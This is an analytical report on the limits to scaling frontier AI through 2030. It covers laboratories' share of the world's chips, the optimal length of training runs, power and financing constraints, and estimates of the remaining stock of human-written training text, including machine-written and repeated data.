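Estimates of how many chips each laboratory uses are also indirect. The best estimate is for OpenAI, which has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres. That power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* uses the likely mix of chips to convert these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI's computing capacity therefore grew about 17-fold in two years, or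 fourfold a year.

Press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 provide a check. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, this would pay for an average of about 910,000 H100-equivalents that year, close to the average of about 890,000 that steady growth from 386,000 to 1.7 million would give.

Nothing comparable exists for Google DeepMind. You's guess that it uses slightly under half of Google's chips is based mainly on Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* gives 90% confidence intervals for each lab, based on simulations that vary the uncertain inputs.

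### The laboratories' share of the world's chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Installation takes time, so You estimates that about 16 million were in operation, or 12 million if installation takes two quarters. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the operating capacity. Adding xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta brings the share to less than half.

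The two leading laboratories can therefore grow faster than the world's supply for a while by taking over chips that others use now. You gives an example in which they start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their own each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples, as it did in 2025. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year. The last column below repeats the calculation with world compute growing by 2.5 times a year, the current growth rate of chip sales:

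| Years from the start | Share if world compute grows 3× a year | Share if it grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | over 100% |

You's rounded figure is about 80% within five years. At the slower rate, it takes only three years. Growth in the total number of installed chips doesn't slow as soon as sales growth does, but if sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

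Some of this consolidation has already happened. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Not all of the extra spending buys more capacity, because the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026.

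Once the laboratories have most of the world's chips, their computing power can't grow faster than total supply. Supply would then have to quadruple every year for them to keep growing at their present rate. Because performance per dollar improves by 1.49 times a year, capital spending would have to grow by 4/1.49, or about 2.7 times, each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current annual world output. You concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

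This limit applies to all of a laboratory's computing, including experiments and serving customers. A single training run has more room to grow. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak speed, the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025 could do 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use only 0.5% of that. A laboratory whose total computing grows more slowly could therefore keep enlarging its biggest run for some years, but only by taking chips from experiments and from serving the customers whose payments fund the next run.

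### How long a training run can last

Developers can't keep making runs longer, because chips and training methods improve while a run is under way. A rival that starts later with better chips and methods can finish first, or finish at the same time with a better model.

A short calculation shows where the limit lies. Suppose that a developer has fixed the release date and can't change the chips or methods once the run has begun. If their combined quality grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts L years before release uses chips and methods that are e^(−gL) times as good as those available at release. The useful work it does is then proportional to

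L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve by 3 times a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.35 times. The product is 4.05, so g is ln 4.05, or about 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This is also Epoch AI's median estimate.

A training run of six or twelve months does about 94% as much useful work as one of the optimal length, 8.6 months, while a run of 17 months does only 74% as much. Most of the uncertainty about the limit on run length comes from how fast training methods improve. If they improve only 2-fold a year, the limit is about 12 months, and if they improve 6-fold, it is less than six months.

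The length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to a fit to 38 models. If that trend continues, the median estimate is that runs will reach the limit on their length in May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If the median is right, the longest runs now last about seven and a half months and can grow by only another 15%.

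If training runs stop getting longer, compute growth falls from 5× a year to 5/1.4, or about 3.6×, unless developers add chips faster. Epoch AI mentions that they could do this by building training clusters more quickly or spreading a run across several clusters. Developers can also add new chips during a run, which weakens the assumption that the choice of hardware is final. But they would still give up the chance to restart with better methods, which matter much more than hardware in this calculation.

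### Power, construction and local opposition

A training run needs its chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections, and those places need electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power in a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth by a factor of 2.3 a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, so computing capacity per watt at these sites improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

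If the capacity of the largest site grows 3.3×, runs become 1.4× longer, and a developer uses the whole site for each new run, training compute grows 4.6×. That is close to the historical trend, but only as long as runs keep getting longer.

In August 2024, the largest AI data center had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The largest now is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million. Building a site with a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years, so most of the largest sites of 2028 are already planned or under construction. Meta's Hyperion, for example, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no site is larger by then, the record will be about 20% below the 4.6 million that the trend since August 2024 would give.

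Some sites are running late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that Microsoft, one of the four largest American cloud spenders, cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

Voters may cause longer delays. Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*, reports that data centres featured in 41 ballot measures across ten American states in November 2026, and that voters backed some form of restriction in all but one. Their worries included electricity bills and water. In Texas, the winning candidate for governor had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data centres.

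After the elections, UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity planned for 2028 at risk, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. If that share held in 2028, losing 30% of US additions would reduce world additions by about 22%. With supply growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would make up this loss in a little over three months.

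A single bad year therefore matters less than it appears from the headline figure, and companies could move some of the chips to other countries. Restrictions that last and spread would do more harm because they would lower the growth rate.

### Memory chips

An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so manufacturers surround its processor with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips with very wide connections to the processor. They join the parts using a process called advanced packaging. A shortage of memory or packaging limits the number of finished chips, no matter how many processors the factories can make.

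Ordinary memory became scarce in 2025. Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, notes that the price of a common type of computer memory rose from $110 in May to $415 in December. He thinks data centre delays are usually caused by shortages of power, chips, memory or construction workers, though many people wrongly blame nervous investors. This is one blogger's reading, but Microsoft's late deliveries are consistent with it.

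The shortage hasn't stopped production from growing. Shipments of Google's own AI chips, which Broadcom helps to make, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, and their combined computing capacity doubled. Epoch AI also calculates an index of the world's capacity to run AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index grew by 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity alone grew by 2.6 times. If memory were holding the industry back badly, one would expect the index to grow more slowly than computing capacity.

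Epoch AI finds some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. Any slowdown could also reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had no recorded sales by July 2026. Scarce memory may be slowing the growth of supply but hasn't stopped it.

### Whether investors will keep paying

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald puts their combined plans for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that capital spending by nine American and Chinese companies will rise 60%, from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. With performance per dollar rising by 49%, that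 would buy about 2.4 times as much computing power as in 2026, nearly the current growth rate.

The cloud companies used to pay for their capital spending out of earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on borrowing, selling shares or running down savings, and therefore on what investors believe about future revenue.

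Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders are still willing to finance AI compute. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. It didn't need to have the money itself, because a separate company, created for the purpose, borrows $34.5 billion in stages, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips, and Broadcom covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

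Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without its support. A similar arrangement supported by Google raised about $15.2 billion for the buildings. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

That conclusion fits Anthropic better than it fits the industry. Broadcom and Google sell the equipment and have strong finances, so their guarantees make the loans safer, but guarantees on this scale also move the risk onto the suppliers. If AI revenue fell short across the industry, the suppliers would lose sales just as the guarantees came due.

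Smaller cloud companies already pay much more to borrow. On 5 November 2026, the annual cost of insuring five-year debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record of about $12.70 per $100 of debt. The Information, writing about a panel of executives from CoreWeave and two similar companies, describes capital rather than compute as the main bottleneck. This is most likely to be true for borrowers like these.

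The price of CoreWeave's insurance peaked during a sharp fall in technology shares. After Democratic victories in the midterm elections, investors feared that governments would delay data centres, and on 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. The hundred largest companies on the exchange lost $2.5 trillion in value. Nvidia fell 9% and its competitor AMD 17%, but Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2.2% each.

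Choe (2026), in *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*, reports that by 11 November the American market had nearly recovered from the fall and CoreWeave's shares had risen by 24.7% in a day. A few days of lower share prices don't change how many chips arrive next year, since companies ordered those long ago. But the episode showed how quickly financing could become more expensive for weaker borrowers.

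A longer-term worry is that the investments won't earn enough. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, calculates that the owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion. If spending continues at its current pace, companies may have to write off more than $3.5 trillion of it by 2030.

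The estimate depends on how much of customers' spending on AI reaches the owners of the data centres, which Gartner assumes is no more than 30%. It also depends on revenue forecasts in a market where Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in five months. Even so, the owners' revenue would have to be 2.4 times Gartner's upper figure to earn the full 12% return, though they could earn less than that without losing money.

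Gartner forecasts that AI capital spending will rise from nearly $1 trillion in 2026 to almost $2 trillion a year by 2030, growth of only about 19% a year. With better chips, the computing power that companies buy would grow by a factor of about 1.8 each year.

### Forecasts to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI published a study of whether scaling could continue through 2030. It examined electrical power, chip production, data supply and the delays in passing signals between chips. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

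Construction has kept up with that forecast so far. The largest data centre has grown nearly twentyfold since the study came out, and gigawatt sites now take about two years to build. Two other developments count against the forecast: the best models stopped following the compute trend for a time, and chip sales now grow 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023.

Suppose that the largest run at the end of 2025 used 10²⁷ FLOP. With growth of 5× a year, runs reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP early in 2029. With 3.6×, they get there early in 2030, and with 2.5×, late in 2031. The possible paths are far apart by then:

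| Growth in training compute per year | What would produce it | Increase over four years | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Spending on the largest run keeps growing 3.5× a year | 625× | 17 months |
| 3.6× | Runs stop getting longer, but everything else continues | 170× | 22 months |
| 2.5× | The largest runs grow only as fast as chip sales do now | 39× | 2.5 years |
| 1.8× | Spending on runs grows as Gartner expects AI capital spending to | 10× | 4 years |
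| 1.5× | Spending stays flat and only chips improve | 5× | nearly 6 years |

Epoch AI's publications differ on whether growth in compute is likely to continue. *Trends in AI* says the present trends appear "set to continue through 2030", while You calls the scaling of compute "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". They differ partly because You considers all of a laboratory's compute, which reaches its limit sooner than the compute used for a single training run.

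For training compute to keep growing 5× a year until 2030, the cost of the largest run would have to keep rising 3.5× a year. Epoch AI puts the cost of xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at around $500 million, so a run in 2029 would cost about $75 billion and one in 2030 about $260 billion. The largest run would also have to use a growing share of the world's chips. If supply grew 2.5× a year, that share would rise from 0.5% of a year's world compute at the end of 2025 to about 16% five years later. The same laboratories would also need chips for experiments and customers.

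To stay on the trend, developers would also have to split training runs between sites. A run at the end of 2028 would use about 1.25 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Hyperion could do about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months if used for nothing else, so the run would need the equivalent of three or four such sites.

Keeping chip sales growing by 2.5 times a year would also require capital spending to grow by about 1.7 times a year, from $1 trillion in 2026 to about $8 trillion in 2030. That is four times Gartner's forecast for 2030. So even the 2.5× path, which looks cautious, requires enormous growth in AI revenue.

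A slowdown would probably begin around 2027, when longer training runs stop adding to growth. The leading laboratories' compute could still grow faster than the industry's for a few years if they took a larger share of its chips. Towards the end of the decade, their compute would grow only as fast as the total supply, and that growth would also be slowing if capital spending levelled off. You expects no sudden stop even then, because a constant flow of new chips keeps adding to the installed total for years, and companies can continue to do research and train new models with the chips they have.

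## How much training data exists and how fast it grows

Under compute-optimal training, the number of tokens grows roughly as the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute calls for about 2.2 times as much text every year. People and machines record far more data than that, but most of it is useless for training a language model. The table separates the data that anyone records, the text that developers could train on, and the text that models have read in training:

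| | Latest size | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data created or copied anywhere | 218 zettabytes in 2025 | 1.25× (forecast to 2029) |
| Public human-written text usable for training | about 300 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes | 1.0× to 1.1× |
| Training sets of the largest openly documented models | 30 to 40 trillion tokens | 2.4× from 2010 to 2024, almost no growth since spring 2025 |

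A zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes, or a billion terabytes.

### The world's data in zettabytes

The totals in zettabytes come from the market research firm IDC. Its chief executive, Larini (2026), estimates in *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* that the world produced 6.9 petabytes of data per second in 2025 and forecasts 17.1 in 2029, or 218 zettabytes a year rising to 539. IDC's figure for 2018 was 33 zettabytes, and according to Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says*, the firm then expected 175 for 2025. If IDC has counted the same way throughout, the total grew by about 31% a year from 2018 to 2025, faster than the firm had forecast.

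All the plain text on the pages in Google's index comes to about 2 petabytes. At the 2025 rate, the world generates that many bytes in 0.3 seconds.

The two numbers are so far apart because IDC counts copies. If a million households stream a film, IDC counts it a million times. FutureCIO's *IDC calls for more storage to store data* reports that less than 2% of the 64.2 zettabytes from 2020 survived into 2021. The rest was copies for immediate viewing and temporary files that newer data overwrote. Larini adds that only a tenth of the data is original. The total can therefore double without any new text, because people watch more video at a higher resolution.

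### Estimating the stock of usable text

The standard estimate for text comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data*. They start with the number of pages in Google's index, which Google doesn't publish. They took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web text and looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word occurs on 1% of pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The rest is multiplication:

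| Step | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw text | 510 trillion tokens | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Share good enough to train on | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from repeated passes | 3.9× | 3× to 5× |
| Effective data stock | 300 trillion tokens | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

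The middle values for quality and repetition are the geometric means of the ranges. Multiplying the first three middle values gives 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues got 510 trillion because they ran simulations over the whole ranges. The later steps give about 400 trillion, the figure they use for 2028. In their summary, they round the stock to "on the order of 300 trillion tokens", with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

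The quality adjustment relies on filtering experiments. In one, ordinary filters kept 20% of a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and models did best when trained on the better half of what remained. Adding the other half was no better than repeating the good half. The repetition adjustment relies on a scaling law for models that make several passes through the same text. Under that law, the maximum gain is between 3 and 15 times, but Villalobos and colleagues cut the upper end to 5 because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes.

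The 300 trillion figure therefore counts each token once for every time a model can usefully train on it. The amount of distinct text is closer to 100 trillion tokens, still far more than the roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Villalobos and colleagues also estimated 10 trillion in 2022, assuming that good training data had to be about half books, papers and other curated text. They raised their estimate fivefold after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated text. Models have since been trained on three or four times as much as the 10 trillion estimate, so it looks too small, unless much of their training data was repeated or generated.

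As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the stock of text from the number of internet users and how much each one writes. They calculated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and that the accumulated total is 3,100 trillion. This total includes text that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper bound on the raw text of the indexed web.

### When training sets would reach the stock

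Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training data in two ways and gave each equal weight. The simpler projection extends the past growth trend. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest held about 10 trillion tokens by 2024. At that rate, the largest would reach 400 trillion tokens after 4.2 years, in 2028.

The other projection starts from compute. A compute-optimal model reads about 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20. Putting this into C = 6ND gives

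D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 400 trillion tokens. This projection follows the historical trend until around 2030, then grows more slowly because chips, power and money limit compute.

The combined forecast has a median of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. It assumes compute-optimal training. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter, which makes models cheaper to run, the median becomes 2027. With a hundred times as many, it would have been 2025.

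The compute trends in the previous section give a similar range of dates. If the largest training run at the end of 2025 used 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest runs would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2028 if compute grows 5× a year, and in spring 2030 if it grows 2.5× a year.

In an earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2024. That did not happen, because better filtering and training on the same text more than once made the stock larger than they had assumed.

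### Training sets since 2024

The largest openly documented training sets roughly doubled between mid-2024 and spring 2025 and then stopped growing:

| Model | Release | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
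| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion, including images |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | June 2026 | 33 trillion |

The last figure comes from DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the others from the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table of open models. The sources don't always agree. Epoch AI, for example, lists Llama 4 Scout with 30 trillion tokens. Datasets of this size are no longer confined to large companies. The startup Essential AI released an open dataset of 24 trillion tokens, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025).

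If training sets had grown 2.4× a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates faster growth, of 3.7× a year, which would have taken Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens to about 190 trillion by June 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on only about a ninth of the effective stock.

Some training data is generated by models rather than written by people, including about 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens in Trinity Large's training set.

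The later half of the forecast, 2028 to 2032, now looks more likely. If training sets grow 2.4× a year from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, they will reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028. DeepSeek's training sets have grown by about 1.7× a year since V3, and at that rate they would reach 300 trillion in mid-2030.

However, this evidence comes almost entirely from open models, and the laboratories with the most compute rarely disclose their data. Epoch AI's list gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, which would be half the effective stock. This figure is weak evidence that the stock will run out early, because the same list gives 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day, and no other entry exceeds 36 trillion.

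A better reason to expect an early date is how developers now split compute between model size and training data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, or about 33 trillion in total, using about 10²⁵ FLOP. With the same compute, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have called for fewer than 6 trillion tokens, though that rule was fitted to dense models and may not suit a mixture-of-experts model like this one. At DeepSeek's ratio, a run with a hundred times as much compute (10²⁷ FLOP) would need about 335 trillion tokens. That is more than the whole effective stock, so developers couldn't keep the same ratio at that scale using human-written text alone.

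### Where the 3% growth figure comes from

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) contrast growth of 1.03× a year in web text with growth of 4× a year in compute for pre-training. They cite Villalobos and colleagues, whose own estimate for web text is 0% to 10% a year.

That range is a judgement based on indirect evidence:

- Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade.
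- The average page in Common Crawl gains 2% to 4% more text each year.
- The number of internet users grows by 2% to 4% a year, and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%.
- Between 2% and 16% of web links stop working each year, so people must be adding pages fast enough to replace the losses.
- Internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as an upper limit because most traffic comes from people reading and watching.

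A growth rate of 3% fits the figures for users and page length. The estimate based on uploads suggests faster growth, since 180 to 500 trillion new tokens a year would add 6% to 16% to a total of 3,100 trillion, before subtracting text that disappears.

Common Crawl itself seems to grow faster. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at over 300 billion pages, growing by 3 to 5 billion a month, or 12% to 20% a year. But Common Crawl visits many pages repeatedly. When Villalobos and colleagues examined it, its 250 billion pages came from 75 billion distinct addresses.

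The uncertainty about the growth rate makes little difference to the forecast. Over ten years, the stock would grow 1.3× at 3% a year and 2.6× at 10%. Training sets that grow 2.4× a year would match even the larger increase in 13 months. Growth of 3% adds about 15 trillion tokens of raw text a year, of which perhaps 3 trillion are good enough for training, a tenth of the amount used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

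### Machine-written pages

AI writes some of the new text. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI* (2026) used a detection program to check almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl for AI-written text. According to TechRadar's *The death of the human web*, 9.6% of a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026 showed signs of AI authorship, as did 35% of the pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The share was about 10% for .com addresses and 1% for the sites of American universities and government bodies (The Next Web, 2026).

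A study by the company Graphite found a higher share in a narrower sample, limited to 55,400 articles and lists published between January 2020 and March 2026. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that mainly AI-written pieces made up 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and have stayed at about half since early 2025. Detectors make mistakes, and many writers now use AI for part of a text, so these percentages are not exact.

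If web text grows by 3% a year and machines write between a third and a half of the new pages, human-written text grows by 1.5% to 2% a year. Human-written text could be growing faster if the machine-written pages are in addition to what people would have written. Text from models may still be useful for training, but it doesn't add to the stock of human text that the forecast counts.

### Blocked and disputed text

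Publishers have also begun to close their sites to the crawlers that collect training data. Nicola Jones reported in Nature in December 2024 on an audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues of the best and most heavily used web sources in three common training sets. The share of tokens that sites had put off limits to crawlers rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024.

If demand grows 2.4× a year, losing a third of the whole stock would mean it is fully used less than six months sooner. But blocking affects the best sources most, so the loss in quality is probably greater than the loss in quantity. Blocking can't remove the copies that developers already hold, so it mainly reduces the supply of new text.

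A court ruling could also apply to those copies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and eight other newspapers filed a similar suit in April 2024. OpenAI said the first suit had no merit, and defenders of training on public text argue that a model may learn from it just as a person may. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that the legal status of training was still unclear in November 2026. In its survey, 64% of AI practitioners and 90% of the public opposed training on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent.

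The Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, gives an idea of how much text developers could still use in the worst case, where they needed permission for everything else. It holds 8 terabytes, or about 2 trillion tokens at four bytes each, which is 6% of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. Developers would have to license an enormous amount of text to make up the difference. OpenAI told Nature that it already obtains non-public data through partnerships. Longpre expects such deals to hurt academics most, because they can't pay as much as companies.

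### Private text and conversations with models

People write far more in private than in public. Villalobos and colleagues made rough estimates for private text and for other kinds of data, all converted into text tokens:

| Kind of data | Stock in tokens | Added each year |
|---|---|---|
| Closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram | 760 trillion | about 10 trillion on Facebook alone |
| Messaging apps | over 1,000 trillion | 165 trillion |
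| Email | no estimate | 625 trillion, if a tenth of emails are unique |
| Images | 300 trillion | about 30 trillion |
| Video | 1,350 trillion | about 135 trillion |
| Astronomy and genomics | 10¹⁸ at face value | several million terabytes |

Most estimates of the total stock of data come from multiplying one recent year's data by about ten, which implies that the stock grows by roughly 10% a year, and more slowly as the total builds up. Nobody measured that growth directly. The estimate for closed platforms is extrapolated from a few sites using their share of web traffic, and Villalobos and colleagues trust it only to within a factor of ten.

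The estimate for messaging apps also contains an error. It counts the average WhatsApp message, which has 5.66 words in the cited source, as 4.5 tokens. At 0.8 words per token, the message should be about 7 tokens, so Meta's apps would add about 260 trillion tokens a year instead of 165 trillion.

Private text would delay a data shortage only briefly, even if developers could use all of it. By one estimate, adding closed platforms and messaging apps to the indexed web would bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens and delay the shortage by a year and a half. Villalobos told Nature that a stock ten times as large would delay it by only about three years. No developer could get all the private text, because competing companies hold it and using private messages would be a serious breach of privacy. Companies use some of their own data. Meta trains on sound and images from its virtual-reality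 headsets, but Zoom's terms rule out training on customers' content.

Conversations with chatbots are another source that only the companies running them can use. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than Qwen3's entire training set. The total has presumably grown a lot since then. The users' own questions and corrections, which would carry new information from people, probably amount to much less text, but companies haven't published figures for them.

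Developers could also pay people to write new text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is no more than the large cloud companies now spend on data centres, but the text would probably not be worth reading. Paid writing makes more sense for small amounts of expert text.

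### Images, video and sensor recordings

Comparing video with text requires a rate for converting video into tokens, and the result depends almost entirely on that rate. Image encoders often turn a picture into hundreds of tokens, but one estimate puts the information in a picture at no less than about three tokens of text. Villalobos and colleagues used a value in between, 30 tokens per image, and treated each second of video as one image.

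People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. Ten years at that rate, divided by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic, gives about 135 trillion seconds of video across the internet. At the paper's stated rate of 30 tokens per second, that is about 4,000 trillion tokens, but the paper reports 1,350 trillion, which matches 10 tokens per second. If nearly all the useful information is in the speech, which carries at most 5 tokens per second, the total is under 700 trillion.

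Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, reached a much more optimistic view by counting raw data. He calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens. But neighbouring moments of vision are nearly identical, so the child learns nothing new from most of that data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that a video frame contains less meaning than a paragraph, and that developers need new techniques to extract a useful training signal from video.

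Video has an advantage over text because cameras can produce more of it without anyone having to write. Manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would produce over 1,000 times as much video as the web holds now.

Robots could collect a different kind of data by recording what they do and what happens as a result. LeCun expects AI to need this kind of experience to reach human level. The amounts in use so far seem small. The only robotics system in Epoch AI's list of language training sets is DeepMind's Gato from 2022, whose 520 billion data points also include games and text. There is no estimate of the stock of robot recordings comparable to the one for web text, and no reliable estimate of how fast it grows. Most of these recordings don't exist yet, so their growth depends on how many robots companies build and whether they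 share the data.

Scientific instruments in astronomy and genomics already produce several million terabytes of data a year, but the data is noisy and highly repetitive, and nobody knows how much of it would help a model with language.

### Whether other data can replace text

The clearest measurement of how well other data can replace ordinary text is for computer code. Villalobos and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in which adding code or repeating the remaining text made up for the loss of as much as 75% of the text. But code is also written and published by people, so it doesn't solve a shortage of human writing.

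Evidence shows that training on images alongside text can help. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues found in 2023 that several kinds of data have some synergy with text when a model trains on an even mix of both. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on its model, says that training on text and images together improves both abilities, and recommends mixing in a small share of images from early on. Moonshot trained this model on about 15 trillion mixed tokens, on top of the 15.5 trillion used to train its predecessor.

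A model that gains from images when text is plentiful may still do badly if images have to replace missing text. Finding out would require training models on less and less text and measuring how many image or video tokens it takes to bring the loss on text back to its original level. Without that measurement, adding 1,350 trillion tokens of video to 300 trillion tokens of text has no clear meaning. Villalobos told Nature that there seems to be some transfer between many types of data, but that he was "not very hopeful" about relying on specialised scientific data.

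## Repeating, rewriting and generating data when fresh text runs short

Developers who run short of fresh text can use extra compute to train repeatedly on the text they already have, have a model rewrite it, or train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. To measure how far compute can replace data, researchers usually estimate how much fresh text would have produced the same improvement.

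### What a repeated token is worth

Most large language models before 2023 read their training text only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested what further passes add by training about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their formula converts repeated text into the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−r/15))

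Here U is the number of different tokens and r is the number of repeats after the first pass. The first repeats are worth almost as much as fresh text, and each later one is worth about 6% less than the one before.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4U | 3.7U |
| 16 | 16U | 10.5U |
| 44 | 44U | 15.1U |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 16U |

In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. This difference is about 3% of the excess loss under the corrected Chinchilla formula. Four passes became the usual rule of thumb for repeating data.

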